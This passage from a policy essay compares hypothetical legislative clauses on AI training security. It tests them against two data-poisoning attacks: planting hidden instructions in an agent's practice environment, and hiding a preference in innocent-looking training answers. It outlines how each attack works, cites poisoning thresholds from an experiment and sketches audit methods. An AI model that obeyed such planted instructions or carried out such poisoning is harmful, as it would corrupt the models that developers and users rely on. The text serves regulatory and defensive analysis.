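Two recent attacks make a fair trial of these ideas. In *environment poisoning*, described in *Malice in Agentland* in October 2025, the attacker hides an instruction where an agent practises, and the recordings of its mistakes become training data. Phantom Transfer, published in February 2026, hides a preference in innocent-looking answers. Imagine three legislators who each drafted a clause on training security in the summer of 2025, before either attack was public. One names attacks:

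> Before training, the developer must screen its data for files that no longer match their recorded checksums, examples with wrong labels, and phrases paired with a harmful response.

Another names a property, along with the attacker's powers:

> An attacker who controls any one source the model learns from, and who knows the developer's defences, must not be able to make the released model do something unapproved by the developer in more than 1% of the situations the attacker chooses.

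The last keeps that property and adds a list:

> 1. The developer must meet the 1% limit whether or not an attack is on the regulator's list.
> 2. Every year, and after any major change in training methods, an independent team must test the developer's training pipeline against every attack on the current list and others the team chooses.
> 3. The developer must use the listed safeguards or show the team that an alternative works at least as well. If no known safeguard stops an attack, the developer must restrict who can supply its data and warn its customers.
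> 4. A developer that has done all this must still repair or withdraw a poisoned model, but pays no fine.

| Clause | Environment poisoning | Phantom Transfer | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Arguably covered | Not covered | Screening records, and how much known poison the screen catches |
| Property | Covered | Covered | Results of whichever attacks the auditor thinks of |
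| Combined | Covered | Covered | Results of the listed attacks, which regulators can compare between companies, plus the team's own attacks |

The clause on attacks might cover environment poisoning, because a poisoned recording pairs a hidden instruction with a harmful response. But a company could easily assume that the screening duty applied only to data it had collected, not to recordings it had made. The property clause makes that mistake less likely, because a web page or tool that the agent uses during practice is a source it learns from.

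Under the combined clause, an auditor could test for the attack with fairly little work once it was on the list. The team would hide instructions in a copy of the practice environment and count how many bad recordings reached the training set. In the published shop experiment, the attack failed with 40 bad recordings and worked with 100, so a filter that missed 30 would probably have been good enough there, and one that missed 120 would not. The threshold may differ for other agents, so the team would sometimes have to train a small agent to find it.

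A company could fully comply with the clause on attacks and still train on data poisoned by Phantom Transfer, because every file would match its checksum, the answers would look normal and no phrase would trigger anything. Adding the attack to that clause later would help little, because screening barely detects it.

The property clause covers the attack if the poisoned answers come from one supplier. The company would then be in breach without knowing how to comply, and an auditor who had never heard of Phantom Transfer would probably not notice the breach. The clause would still give the company a reason to buy data from several suppliers, which might help because the attack depends on the share of examples that are poisoned.

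With the combined clause, the team could add a Phantom Transfer dataset to the company's other data, run everything through the company's filters, fine-tune a small model on what remained and ask it to name its favourite country or leader. Clean models almost never named the researchers' targets, so a successful attack would be obvious. Most companies would probably fail today. Under paragraph 3, they would then have to restrict suppliers and warn customers, but this would not make the model safe, and the regulator would still have to decide whether to allow its sale for sensitive uses.

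The combined clause is also the most expensive. The ten-person company that screens job applicants could hardly afford an independent team every year. It might be better off buying a model from a developer that had passed and having a team test only the company's own fine-tuning.

### Who keeps the list, and who answers for it

Expert lists can be criticised because nobody elected the experts and many of them work for companies whose products the list will test. A chip maker has little interest in adding an attack that its own chip would fail. Thaw argues in *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* that private companies have the best information about threats and defences, so legislatures are right to "deliberately encode regulatory capture into the rulemaking process".

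The information argument is strong in AI, where a few laboratories know most about how training works. It supports consulting companies but doesn't require letting them make the final decision. In the EU scheme, national authorities endorse the experts' document and the Commission adopts it. The public can also comment, as it could from August to October 2025 on the European Commission's *Draft Commission Implementing Regulation amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2025).

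Those checks help to explain why the process took 22 months. A regulator could act faster and keep oversight by letting experts add an attack provisionally, with published reasons, and requiring officials to confirm or remove it within a year. Removing an attack should need official approval from the start, because a company's influence would do the most damage there.

A list kept by a public agency is also at risk. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, quotes a security executive who doubts that anyone will make sure agencies assess their risks properly, given deep cuts to CISA's budget and workforce. If a list-keeper stops working, a duty defined only by its list stops growing, but the 1% limit in the combined clause would still apply.

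ENISA's document gives only an outline of each smart-card attack and refers readers to the certification bodies for details, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the tests are. Withholding the details protects cards already in people's wallets, because detailed instructions would make them easier to attack. As safeguards, the scheme lets the manufacturer challenge a score before certification and requires ENISA to publish a document for each certificate that sets out the security claims the laboratory evaluated.

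Other schemes are more open. PSA Certified, which tests chips for connected devices, publishes its catalogue of attacks, most recently as GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025). AI regulators could do the same, because researchers have already published most of the attacks that would go on the list. Regulators would need to keep secret only the examples in the next test.

**Uncertain liability.** A company could pass every listed test and still break the law, because it must also keep the required property. Companies that faced the Pentagon's demand to fix flaws "in a timely manner" had a similar complaint. The smart-card scheme reduces this problem. New versions of the experts' documents apply only to certifications that start after they take effect, and a product that fails reassessment usually loses its certificate.

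Paragraph 4 of the combined clause borrows that idea by separating the duty to repair from the fine. A company that is safe from fines might do only what is on the list, but it would still have a reason to look further, because repairing or withdrawing a model can cost more than a fine. The legislator could also deny this protection to a company that knew of an unlisted attack and ignored it. Proving what the company knew would be easier if the law required it to keep a dated log of the attacks its staff had reviewed and what they decided to do about each one.
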